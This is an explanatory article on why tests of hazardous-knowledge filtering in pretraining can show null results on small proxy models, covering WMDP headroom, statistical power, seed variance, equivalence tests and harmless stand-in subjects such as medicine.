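# Floor effects when testing hazardous-knowledge removal on small proxy models

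## Why a removal test on a small model can show nothing

Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from a language model's training data. A filter may delete whole documents or only single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and predicts. It runs before pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from a large body of text, so the model never trains on the deleted text. In AI safety, the usual target is knowledge that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

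Removing hazardous knowledge after training has proved difficult. A developer can train a finished model to refuse questions or scramble what it has stored about a subject. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small body of text) consistently undo the existing methods. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered the data before training. One version of their filter kept documents that contained at most one term from a list compiled from biology papers. It sent the rest to a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to decide which to delete.

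Many developers now report filtering some of their training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company removed certain harmful CBRN data before training these two open-weight models. Meta's *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* lists training-data filtering among the protections for Muse Spark, an April 2026 model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from biology. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. But O'Brien and colleagues surveyed large developers'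 statements in 2025 and found none that said precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents that accompany a release, still often omit the amount of data filtered.

Most public evidence on the effect of filtering comes from experiments with pairs of models trained from scratch. The unfiltered model is trained on the whole corpus, and the filtered model on the same corpus without the removed text. Researchers keep everything else the same as far as possible. They then test both models on the forget domain, the subject the filtered model should not know, and on the retain domain, the subjects it should still know. Both models have to be trained from scratch because nobody can fully undo the effect of training on a text.

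The filtered and unfiltered models also have to train on the same amount of text, or the filtered model might do worse simply because it trained on less. In the Anthropic study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that it held as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models had 6.9 billion parameters, used a little of the filtered models' text twice so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

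A good classifier does not guarantee a good filter, so checking the classifier is no substitute for training models on the filtered data, though it would take much less compute. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents. The best was a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, to flag harmful content. It reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean that it missed no harmful documents and flagged no harmless ones. But when they added it as a second step after a classifier that used less compute and trained models on the remaining documents, those models answered hazardous questions slightly better than models trained without any filter.

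Each candidate filter needs its own training run. To find out how strict a filter should be, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, varied the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50% and trained a separate 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Nearly everyone lacks the resources to do the same with the largest models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call training even one model for each set of permitted capabilities prohibitively costly at that scale. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that public work of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow, and that the companies that could afford it reveal little about their training data.

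Researchers therefore train small, cheap proxy models to predict how the same choice of data would affect a much larger model. Rathi and Radford trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues went from 50 million to 5 billion. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues were a compromise. They trained these models only until the unfiltered one answered half the questions on a standard hazard test correctly, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments.

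That test is part of WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge adjacent to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Subject experts wrote the four-option questions in its biology part, WMDP-Bio, which covers six topics, including dual-use virology, reverse genetics and viral vectors. The questions are harmless in themselves, and a high score indicates factual knowledge close to the hazardous material, not the ability to make a weapon.

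### The floor effect

A floor effect occurs when a test fails to show a difference because the scores are already at or near the lowest informative value. On four-option questions, that value is 25%, the average score from guessing. Suppose an unfiltered model answers 260 of 1,000 such questions correctly and an otherwise identical filtered model answers 250. Guessing gives 250 correct answers on average, and luck typically moves the count by about 14 in either direction. The ten-question difference therefore doesn't show whether the filter removed any knowledge.

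In this example, the unfiltered model already scores at chance, so no drop can appear after filtering. The test would produce the same pair of scores whether the filter deleted every relevant document or none.

Rathi and Radford encountered this problem. They write that they lacked the resources to train models large enough "to get signal on actual dangerous capabilities", so they removed medical knowledge instead, a harmless subject that small models can learn more easily. Even then, their smaller unfiltered models were "too weak to get any signal on whether filtering was actually a useful ..." when tested on medical exam questions. They used the question tests only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models and compared the smaller ones by their prediction error on medical text. Even at 1.8 billion parameters, early models trained on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, did poorly on the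 relevant benchmarks, so Rathi and Radford switched to a selection of educational pages from the same collection. They attribute part of the difficulty to the tests, many of which researchers built to evaluate unlearning, the removal of knowledge from finished models. Some of these tests require abilities that appear only in large models.

A model can score at chance and still have learned something, because multiple-choice accuracy records only whether the model ranks the right option first. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the question is still marked wrong. Small models may well have many such partly learned facts, and a filter that removed all of them would not change the score.

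The floor can also interfere when the unfiltered model scores well. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 50%, and a thorough filter and a merely adequate one each lower that score to the 25% floor. The drop shows that both filters had an effect, but the scores can't show which filter was more thorough or how much knowledge either left behind.

Rathi and Radford's largest models come close to this case. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the filtered models scored around chance whether the filter had removed whole documents or single tokens. Prediction error on medical text showed a large difference between the two methods. The unfiltered model matched the document-filtered model's error after roughly a thirtieth of its training compute, and the token-filtered model's after less than one seven-thousandth. The token-filtered models also did worse than the document-filtered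 ones on questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, but someone with only the MedMCQA scores would have had little reason to prefer one method over the other.

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained reached the floor on WMDP-Bio itself. They performed at chance on a version of the benchmark scored by the probability that a model gave each answer on its own, without a list of options to compare. The stronger of the two filters removed nearly twice as many documents from the last phase of training as the weaker one, but with scores at chance, the test cannot show whether removing the extra documents had any further effect.

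### What a null result can mean

When the filtered and unfiltered models score alike on the forget domain, there are at least three possible explanations. First, the filter may have failed, perhaps because it let through too many relevant documents, or because the model pieced the subject together from harmless documents that the filter correctly kept. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data in this way as an unresolved question. Second, the filter may have worked, but the test could not detect the effect because it had too few questions, the questions were too hard, or the model handled their format badly. Third, the model may have been too small to learn the subject from any data, in which case there was nothing to remove and the result has no bearing on the filter. The first explanation calls for repairing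 the filter, the second for changing the test, and the third for training a larger model, but the two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Other results from the same experiment sometimes narrow the possible explanations. Chen and colleagues' two-step filter left scores on hazardous questions slightly higher. This looks like a real failure, because the less compute-intensive classifier, used alone in the same set-up, lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each figure uncertain by 0.4 points. The unfiltered model had therefore learned something, and the questions could detect its loss. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which the prompt had done so well. Their explanation is plausible, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, which leaves little room to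 distinguish a weak filter from a useless one.

A null result can also come from a bad comparison, even when the models are large. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, looked for the effect of filtering on gpt-oss, for which the company had roughly halved several biology data sets on top of its CBRN filter. The study compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving, after training both to stop refusing. The biology scores of gpt-oss were "not off trend", and the study concluded that filtering had brought no easy wins. A floor effect is an unlikely explanation, since gpt-oss did well on several of the biology tests. But the two models were not a matched pair, and any other difference between them could have masked a drop. Halving a data set is also a much milder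 treatment than removing it. In a series of forum posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien found OpenAI's negative result hard to reconcile with the positive ones from his own team and from Anthropic, and asked for more public research on filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues provide the clearest example of a test failing to detect a filter's effect. They trained protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in a protein much as a text model fills in words. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and were trained with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models measurably worse at filling in viral proteins at every size. On a harder task, ranking mutations by their effect on a viral protein, it caused a significant drop only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

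The test can miss the filter's effect on small models mostly because the small unfiltered models had not yet learned much of what they could about mutations from viral data. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models' rankings of viral mutations improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale where 0 means no relation to the laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement, while the filtered models' rankings improved by only 0.071. The small number of tests may also have contributed, since the average covers only 31 sets of laboratory measurements for viral proteins and a small drop could go undetected. A researcher who had trained only the pair with 150 million parameters, and tested it only on mutations, would have recorded a null result for a filter that had already made the same model worse at modeling viral sequences.

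## Checking that the unfiltered model has something to lose

Before training any filtered model, a researcher can check whether the unfiltered model is too small to know the subject by testing it on the forget-domain questions and subtracting the chance level from its score. The difference is the headroom, the largest drop that a filter could cause. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a model that scores 40% has 15 points of headroom, and one that scores 26% has 1 point.

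Even a large model can score near chance before any filtering. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score about 25%. A filter for any of those subjects would have removed almost nothing that this exam could measure.

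Even a perfect filter may not bring the score down to chance (25%), because some questions in a hazard test don't depend on hazardous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from finished models, had human raters check 128 questions from the cyber part of WMDP. They judged 20 to be harmless, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. The model scored 58% before any removal. If it fell to chance on the other 108 questions and still got 58% of the harmless ones right, it would score about 30%. Removing all the dangerous knowledge would then lower the score by only 28 points, although it started 33 points above chance. Someone who expected 25% would wrongly conclude that about a sixth of that knowledge had survived.

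### The relative score

Chen and colleagues report the effect of their filter as the share of the headroom that remains:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

A relative score of 1 means filtering made no difference to accuracy, and 0 means the filtered model is at chance. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered model scored 30.8%, which is 5.8 points above, so the relative score is 5.8/8.7, or 0.67. The filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points, which is the "33% relative" reduction in the summary. Dividing the drop by the raw score of 33.7% would give a reduction of only 9%, because 25 of those 33.7 points come from guessing, which filtering can't remove.

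Chen and colleagues don't define the ±0.4 on each accuracy. Suppose it is one standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, and that the errors in the two scores are independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points. The drop of 2.9 points is about five times as large, which chance would almost never produce. The 33% reduction is less certain because the headroom in the denominator also has an error. Its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction is 22% to 44%.

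The ±0.4 may also be too small. According to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, WMDP has 3,668 questions (1,273 biology, 1,987 cyber and 408 chemistry). Even if Chen and colleagues used all of them, a score of 33.7% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score. If both scores have that error, the drop is about 2.7 standard errors and the 33% has an error of about 11 percentage points. The filter probably still had an effect, but its size could be anywhere from an eighth of the headroom to a little over half.

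If the same filter removed the same third from a smaller model that scored 26.5% unfiltered, the headroom would be 1.5 points and the drop 0.5 points. That drop would be less than one standard error of the difference, even if ±0.4 is right. The relative score would still be 0.67, but its standard error would be 0.32, so the result would be consistent with anything from no removal to almost complete removal.

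### How many questions the test needs

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). O'Brien and colleagues used a subset of 868 WMDP-Bio questions, made by discarding those that three other models could all answer from the options alone. For a model near chance, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for one score on these questions and about 2.1 points for the difference between two such scores.

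Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the test's power). This requires a true drop of about 2.8 standard errors. A measured drop is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a true drop 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold will produce a significant result 80% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for this minimum detectable effect and suggests using it to decide whether a test is worth running. With 868 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points. The unfiltered model therefore has to score about 31%, or 6 points above chance, before the test can reliably detect even the complete removal of its knowledge.

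A filter that removes only part of the knowledge is harder to detect, so the unfiltered model needs a higher score. The table applies the same calculation to the three-part WMDP, two of its parts and the 868-question subset. Each entry is the accuracy the unfiltered model needs for 80% power, assuming a perfect filter would leave the model at 25%.

| Questions | To detect removal of all headroom | To detect removal of half | To detect removal of a third |
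|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (chemistry part of WMDP) | 34% | 44% | 54% |
| 868 (WMDP-Bio subset) | 31% | 38% | 45% |
| 1,273 (all of WMDP-Bio) | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| 3,668 (all of WMDP) | 28% | 31% | 34% |

Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 33.7%. That was barely high enough for them to detect a filter that removed a third of the model's margin above chance, and only if they used all the questions.

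These figures assume that the two scores come from separate exams. Both models answer the same questions, so a researcher can instead average the differences between their scores on each question. Miller shows that this paired comparison has a smaller error whenever the two models tend to get the same questions right. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error of a paired difference is usually close to the error of one model's own score. On 868 questions, that would be about 1.5 points instead of 2.1, and the unfiltered model would need to score 29% instead of 31%. This is probably a best case for a removal test, because a filtered model that only guesses is equally likely to get any question right, so its results on individual questions have little correlation with the unfiltered model's.

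The standard error can also be larger than the formula gives, because questions are not always independent. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that understands the passage may get them all right. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. WMDP-Bio's questions come from scientific papers, and some papers may have supplied more than one. As O'Brien and colleagues note, the benchmark's makers did not publish which question came from which paper, so other researchers can't make the correction.

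### Variation between training runs

Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters and often the order in which it sees the data. Two models trained on the same data will score differently if their seeds differ. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial parameters, and the models' MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points. The error from the choice of questions was smaller, at about 0.37 points, because the exam has about 14,000 questions. Madaan and colleagues conclude that a difference in score between models trained on different data means little unless it exceeds the variation between seeds.

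If scores on hazardous questions varied by the same 0.57 points, two unfiltered models would typically differ by about 0.8 points. A test comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model then couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than 2.3 points, however many questions it had. Training five models of each kind would lower that limit to about one point.

The size of this variation differs between experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when every model saw the data in the same order. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers, and a researcher who trains only one model can't tell whether it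 is an outlier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning runs with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error from the choice of 1,000 questions. Madaan and colleagues found that the error from the choice of questions was larger on most of their benchmarks. Because results from one experiment may not apply to another, researchers should measure the variation in the models they are testing.

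Repeating runs takes the least compute at the smallest model size. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages for training, did this with models of 400 million parameters, training five on each of two data sets. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst model trained on the better data set scored higher than the best model trained on the other. This approach is less useful for a removal test, because the smallest models also tend to have the least room for their scores to fall.

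Another option is to start the filtered and unfiltered models from the same seed and compare them within each pair. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three pairs of 3-billion-parameter models this way to measure the benefit of early training on an artificial language. Average scores for the models without that training ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, while the gain within each pair stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The results were less steady on a grammar test, where the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

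### Equivalence tests

Suppose an unfiltered model scores 26.5% on 868 questions and a filtered one scores 26.0%. The half-point difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from a 3.6-point rise after filtering to a 4.6-point drop. The unfiltered model scored only 1.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so the data are consistent with the filter removing all of the knowledge behind that margin or none of it. This result would justify reporting "no significant difference" but not "no effect".

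The same half-point difference is more informative if the unfiltered model scores 43%. The interval is slightly wider, and its upper end is a drop of 5.2 points. But the model has 18 points of headroom above chance, and the filter probably removed less than 30% of that, which is useful evidence against the filter.

An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then has to rule out both that filtering lowered the true score by more than the margin and that it raised it by more than the margin. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, the researcher can claim that any effect is smaller than the margin. If the interval extends beyond the margin and also includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

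*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method combining equivalence tests with two checks. The first compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to measure how large a difference noise alone produces. The second is a positive control, which uses a case known to contain the effect to show that the test can detect it. In a removal test, the first check could compare two unfiltered models trained from different seeds.

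The margin must be well below the headroom. If the margin is 6 points and the unfiltered model has only 1.5 to lose, even a perfect filter would count as having no effect. But a narrow margin requires a precise test. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two equal models are equivalent, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors. With both models at 43% on 868 questions, that is about 7 points, or nearly two-fifths of the headroom. Unless the researcher uses paired comparisons or more questions, a negative result can at best show that the filter removed less than about two-fifths of what the model knew.

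The same caution applies to claims that a filter did no harm. Chen and colleagues report no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities. They don't give a margin, so readers can't tell how large a loss those tests would have missed.

### How O'Brien and colleagues obtained their headroom

O'Brien and colleagues planned their training so that the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio would have room to fall. They aimed for 50%, twice the chance level. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text in a final stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text was new web pages, about 30% was academic text, most of it scientific papers, and the remaining 20% was instructions and worked answers.

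They chose this mixture partly to raise the unfiltered model's score. It contained more science than the annealing mixture of OLMo 2, the open model family whose recipe they followed, because they wanted a strong baseline for measuring the effect of filtering. They included the instructions to make the model familiar with the question format. They later checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both improved by only about two points on the 868-question subset, so unfamiliarity with the format had not lowered either model's score by much.

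The finished unfiltered model scored 52.8% on all of WMDP-Bio. Some of this score came from questions that a model can answer by comparing the options. On the 868-question subset that excludes them, it scored 43%. This was 18 points above the 25% expected from guessing, enough to reliably detect a filter that removed a little over a third of that margin. Models trained with four combinations of filters scored six to nine points lower.

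O'Brien and colleagues argue that such differences come from filtering because the models had identical settings apart from the data. Scores can still vary between seeds, but that variation is unlikely to explain this result. The four filtered models used different filters, yet they all scored within three points of one another and at least six points below the unfiltered model.

This headroom was expensive. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that each full training run took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 high-end processors, and the computing contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000. More training would have created more headroom. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 67% on WMDP-Bio.

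Adding science to the training mixture costs much less than training a larger model, but the unfiltered model may end up knowing more about the forget domain than an ordinary model of its size would. This makes the experiment better for testing whether a filter works, but less useful for estimating how much hazardous knowledge the filter would remove from a typical model.

### When to call the test uninformative

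A researcher can set a stopping rule once the unfiltered model has been scored. The researcher first estimates the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores, accounting for both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. Multiplying that error by 2.8 gives the smallest drop the test can reliably detect. If the headroom is smaller than this, the researcher should stop and call the test uninformative, because even a perfect filter would often produce a null result. Headroom from harmless questions doesn't count, since a good filter would leave it in place.

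If the model passes this check, the researcher should divide the smallest detectable drop by the headroom to find the smallest share of the knowledge whose removal the test can reliably detect. Any report should include this share with the scores. For example, an unfiltered model that scores 35% on 868 questions has 10 points of headroom, and the smallest detectable drop is a little over 6 points, so the test can reliably detect only filters that remove more than about 60% of the headroom. It could miss a filter that removes half, so a null result would not justify rejecting that filter. A significant drop would still be evidence that the filter had worked.

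Below the stopping point, even a statistically significant drop is suspect. If an unfiltered model's true score is 26.5%, it is only 1.5 points above chance, but a drop on 868 questions must exceed about 4 points to be significant. Most of such a drop would have to come from luck or from some other difference between the models. The researcher should therefore apply the rule before training the filtered model, when stopping can still avoid that run.

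## Choosing a subject that small models can learn

When the unfiltered model scores too close to chance to show a clear drop after filtering, and a larger model would cost too much, researchers can test a different subject. They usually choose a harmless stand-in that small models do learn, such as medicine. They remove it with the kind of filter a developer would use against a hazardous subject, and treat the result as evidence of how that filter would perform on the real target.

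### What researchers have removed

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data and kept biology. A filter for knowledge of biological weapons would also have to remove one subject while keeping a useful, closely related one. Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes and gave the larger ones more text.

They based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they used as tests. The definition covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, immunology and virology. It leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry.

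To find medical tokens, the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They selected about 600 features with medical descriptions and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. Running this procedure over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels.

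Rathi and Radford then filtered tokens in two ways. In one, they left the medical tokens in the context but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder. For comparison, they removed whole documents using another classifier, which flagged 18% of them as medical. The token labels marked only half of the text in those flagged documents as medical.

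Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used two simpler stand-ins. They mainly studied an alternative to filtering that confines a subject to a small set of parameters, which the developer can later delete, but they also trained filtered models for comparison. In the larger experiment, they removed biology from English Wikipedia and trained models with 254 million parameters. They assigned each article to the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were likely to contain more biology.

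In the smaller experiment, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and removed the Spanish. They had machine-translated the Spanish versions, so they knew the language of every story without a classifier and could add errors on purpose and measure the effect. Leaving even a small share of the Spanish stories in the training data made the filtered model much better at Spanish.

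Roland and colleagues also studied removable parameters and trained filtered models for comparison, but their subjects were closer to real hazards. They trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. To this they added about 40 million tokens (0.25% of the data) for each of four subjects: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. One filtered model was trained on none of the four subjects, and four others were trained on one each.

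Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so everything from the virology collection counted as virology. Scientific papers have citations, section headings and formulas that web pages mostly lack, so a model that had never been trained on papers might do badly on virology papers just because the format was new. They therefore included general papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, in every model's training data, and processed them in the same way as the papers on the four subjects.

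Labelling by source avoids classifier errors, but it misses text on the same subject from other sources. An educational web page about viruses would have stayed in the filtered model's training data. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing a specialist collection, and probably understates what a model would lose if a filter removed all virology.

Maiwald and colleagues used nested filters to remove viral proteins from the training data of their protein models. The widest filter removed every viral protein along with close relatives from other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of entries. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

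Unlike in the language-model experiments, the small model in this design is itself the kind of system that developers release. Protein models are much smaller than the leading language models, and developers typically publish their parameters. A result at 650 million or 3 billion parameters therefore applies to a realistic product, without having to be extrapolated to a model a hundred times larger. Viral proteins also carry risk as a subject. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the removed sequences and the code for restoring the lost performance because they considered this material potentially hazardous.

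| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Training data | Subject removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Educational web pages | Medicine | 18% of documents |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | English Wikipedia | Biology | 3.7% of tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 64 million | Children's stories in two languages | Spanish | More than half of tokens |
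| Roland and colleagues | 800 million (50 million to 5 billion in a second experiment) | Web pages, code and papers | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 0.25% of tokens each |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Protein sequences | Viral proteins | 0.11% to 4.8% of entries |

### Supplying more of the subject

A subject that small models could learn may still be too rare in the training data. Rathi and Radford therefore switched from ordinary web pages to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with more biomedical text. O'Brien and colleagues added scientific papers to the last stage of training for the same reason.

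The amount of text on a subject can matter more than one would expect. Experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that halving a model's size may reduce what it learns about a rare subject to almost nothing, rather than by about half.

Gu and colleagues invented 320,000 people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer them from other text. They wrote the facts up as short biographies, mixed them into FineWeb-Edu, and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checking whether it completed the sentence exactly.

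They repeated this with biographies making up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training text. In each case the smallest models recalled almost none of the facts, but above a certain size accuracy rose sharply to more than 60%. The rarer the biographies were, the larger a model had to be to learn them.

Gu and colleagues found the same jump when they kept the model size fixed and varied the share of biographies in the training text. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing until that share exceeded about a quarter. A 410-million-parameter model, which had four times as many people to learn, scored near zero when the share was 30% and about 80% when it was 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on 16 times as much text and saw each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing.

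#### Why a threshold exists

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the limited amount of information a model can store. Training reduces the average prediction error over all the text, so a well-trained model should use its capacity for whatever reduces that average most. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items worth most for their weight.

A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let r be the share of biographies in the training text and M the model's total capacity. Let b be the fall in prediction error on biographies for each unit of capacity used to store them. Let w(M) be the fall in error on web text from the last unit of capacity, when the model uses all of M for web text. Moving one unit of capacity from web text to biographies reduces the average error only if

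r × b > (1 − r) × w(M)

In a small model, w(M) is large because the model still has much common vocabulary and grammar to learn. The right-hand side is then larger, and the model does best to ignore the biographies altogether. As models grow, w(M) shrinks because the remaining patterns in web text are rarer and less useful. At some size the two sides become equal. Every biography is equally common, so b is the same for all of them. Beyond that size, each extra unit of capacity is therefore better used for biographies until the model has stored them all, which is why recall rises so suddenly.

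The formula also explains why a larger r lowers the necessary model size. If the error on web text falls as a power of model size, as Gu and colleagues assume, the critical share of biographies also falls as a power of model size. They found this relationship with both the invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia.

The number of facts in a subject matters as well as its share of the text, because b depends on how often each fact appears. If a researcher halves the number of people but keeps the biographies' share of the text the same, each fact appears twice as often and b doubles. Gu and colleagues tested two remedies based on this idea. They either trained on a random subset of the biographies or added shorter rewordings, so that the same amount of text stated each fact more often. Both remedies helped models memorise significantly more.

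Someone designing a removal test could use the same method. A small model that can't learn a whole field may still learn a narrow part of it that the training data covers repeatedly. The test questions would have to come from that part, and the result would be weak evidence about the rest of the field.

#### How far the threshold applies to real subjects

The exact shares in these experiments probably don't apply to real subjects. Random facts are unusually hard to learn because they have no pattern. Virology papers repeat the same terms and mechanisms, and some of what a model learns from them also helps it predict other text. Roland and colleagues' unfiltered models learned enough from a 0.25% share to predict the specialist text better than the filtered models did.

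Thresholds also appear in tasks that require calculation, not just recall of random facts. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and tested models on 1,000 randomly generated problems. Performance again jumped at a certain model size or share of slope examples in the data.

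A threshold can make a poor filter look as if it removed everything. The 410-million-parameter model recalled about 80% of the facts when biographies were 40% of its data and almost none when they were 30%. A filter that replaced a quarter of the passages about each person with web pages would lower the share from 40% to 30%, and the small model's score would fall almost to zero. A larger model has a lower threshold and might learn most of the facts from the remaining three-quarters.

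A researcher can check for this by training a model on the unfiltered data minus a random quarter of the relevant text. If its score collapses, a low score after filtering doesn't show that the filter was thorough. Gu and colleagues warn more generally that a small model's performance on a rare subject may give little or no indication of how a larger model would perform.

### From the stand-in to the hazard

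#### How common the subject is

Medicine is common on educational web pages, and Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged nearly a fifth of the documents. Shilov and colleagues note that even biology's share of Wikipedia, about 4%, is probably higher than a real target's share of real training data.

The true share depends on how broadly the developer defines the hazard. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% of the training data, and that 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. If that rate held for the whole corpus, about 3.5% of the data was relevant under their definition, close to biology's share of Wikipedia. But that definition includes much ordinary dual-use science, and the details most useful for making a weapon are presumably far rarer. Their share may be closer to the 0.25% shares in Roland and colleagues' experiment.

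Rare subjects are harder to filter accurately. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of relevant documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 18% of the documents are relevant, about 91% of those it flags will be relevant. If only 0.25% are relevant, the figure drops to about 11%, and the rest of the deleted documents will be harmless. A test on medicine would therefore make the filter look much more precise than it would be against a rare hazard.

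On the other hand, fewer documents get through the filter when the subject is rare. The same classifier would leave medical documents making up 0.9% of the corpus, but hazardous documents making up only about 0.01%. A model might learn a lot from the first amount and nothing from the second, so a filter that fails on a common stand-in may still work on a rare hazard. The smaller amount isn't necessarily safe, though. Rathi and Radford point out that sufficiently large models might learn dangerous capabilities from a few examples that slip through.

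#### How much the subject overlaps with others

Spanish is easy to separate from English because many of its words never appear in English stories. Viral proteins were also fairly separate from other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues used an equivalence test to show that filtering changed prediction error on non-viral proteins by less than 0.02 nats.

Biology is harder to isolate because articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also teach some of it. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed those articles, so it removed more knowledge of biology than the weak filter did. As expected, it also did more damage to the neighbouring subjects, though even the weak filter made the model slightly worse at them.

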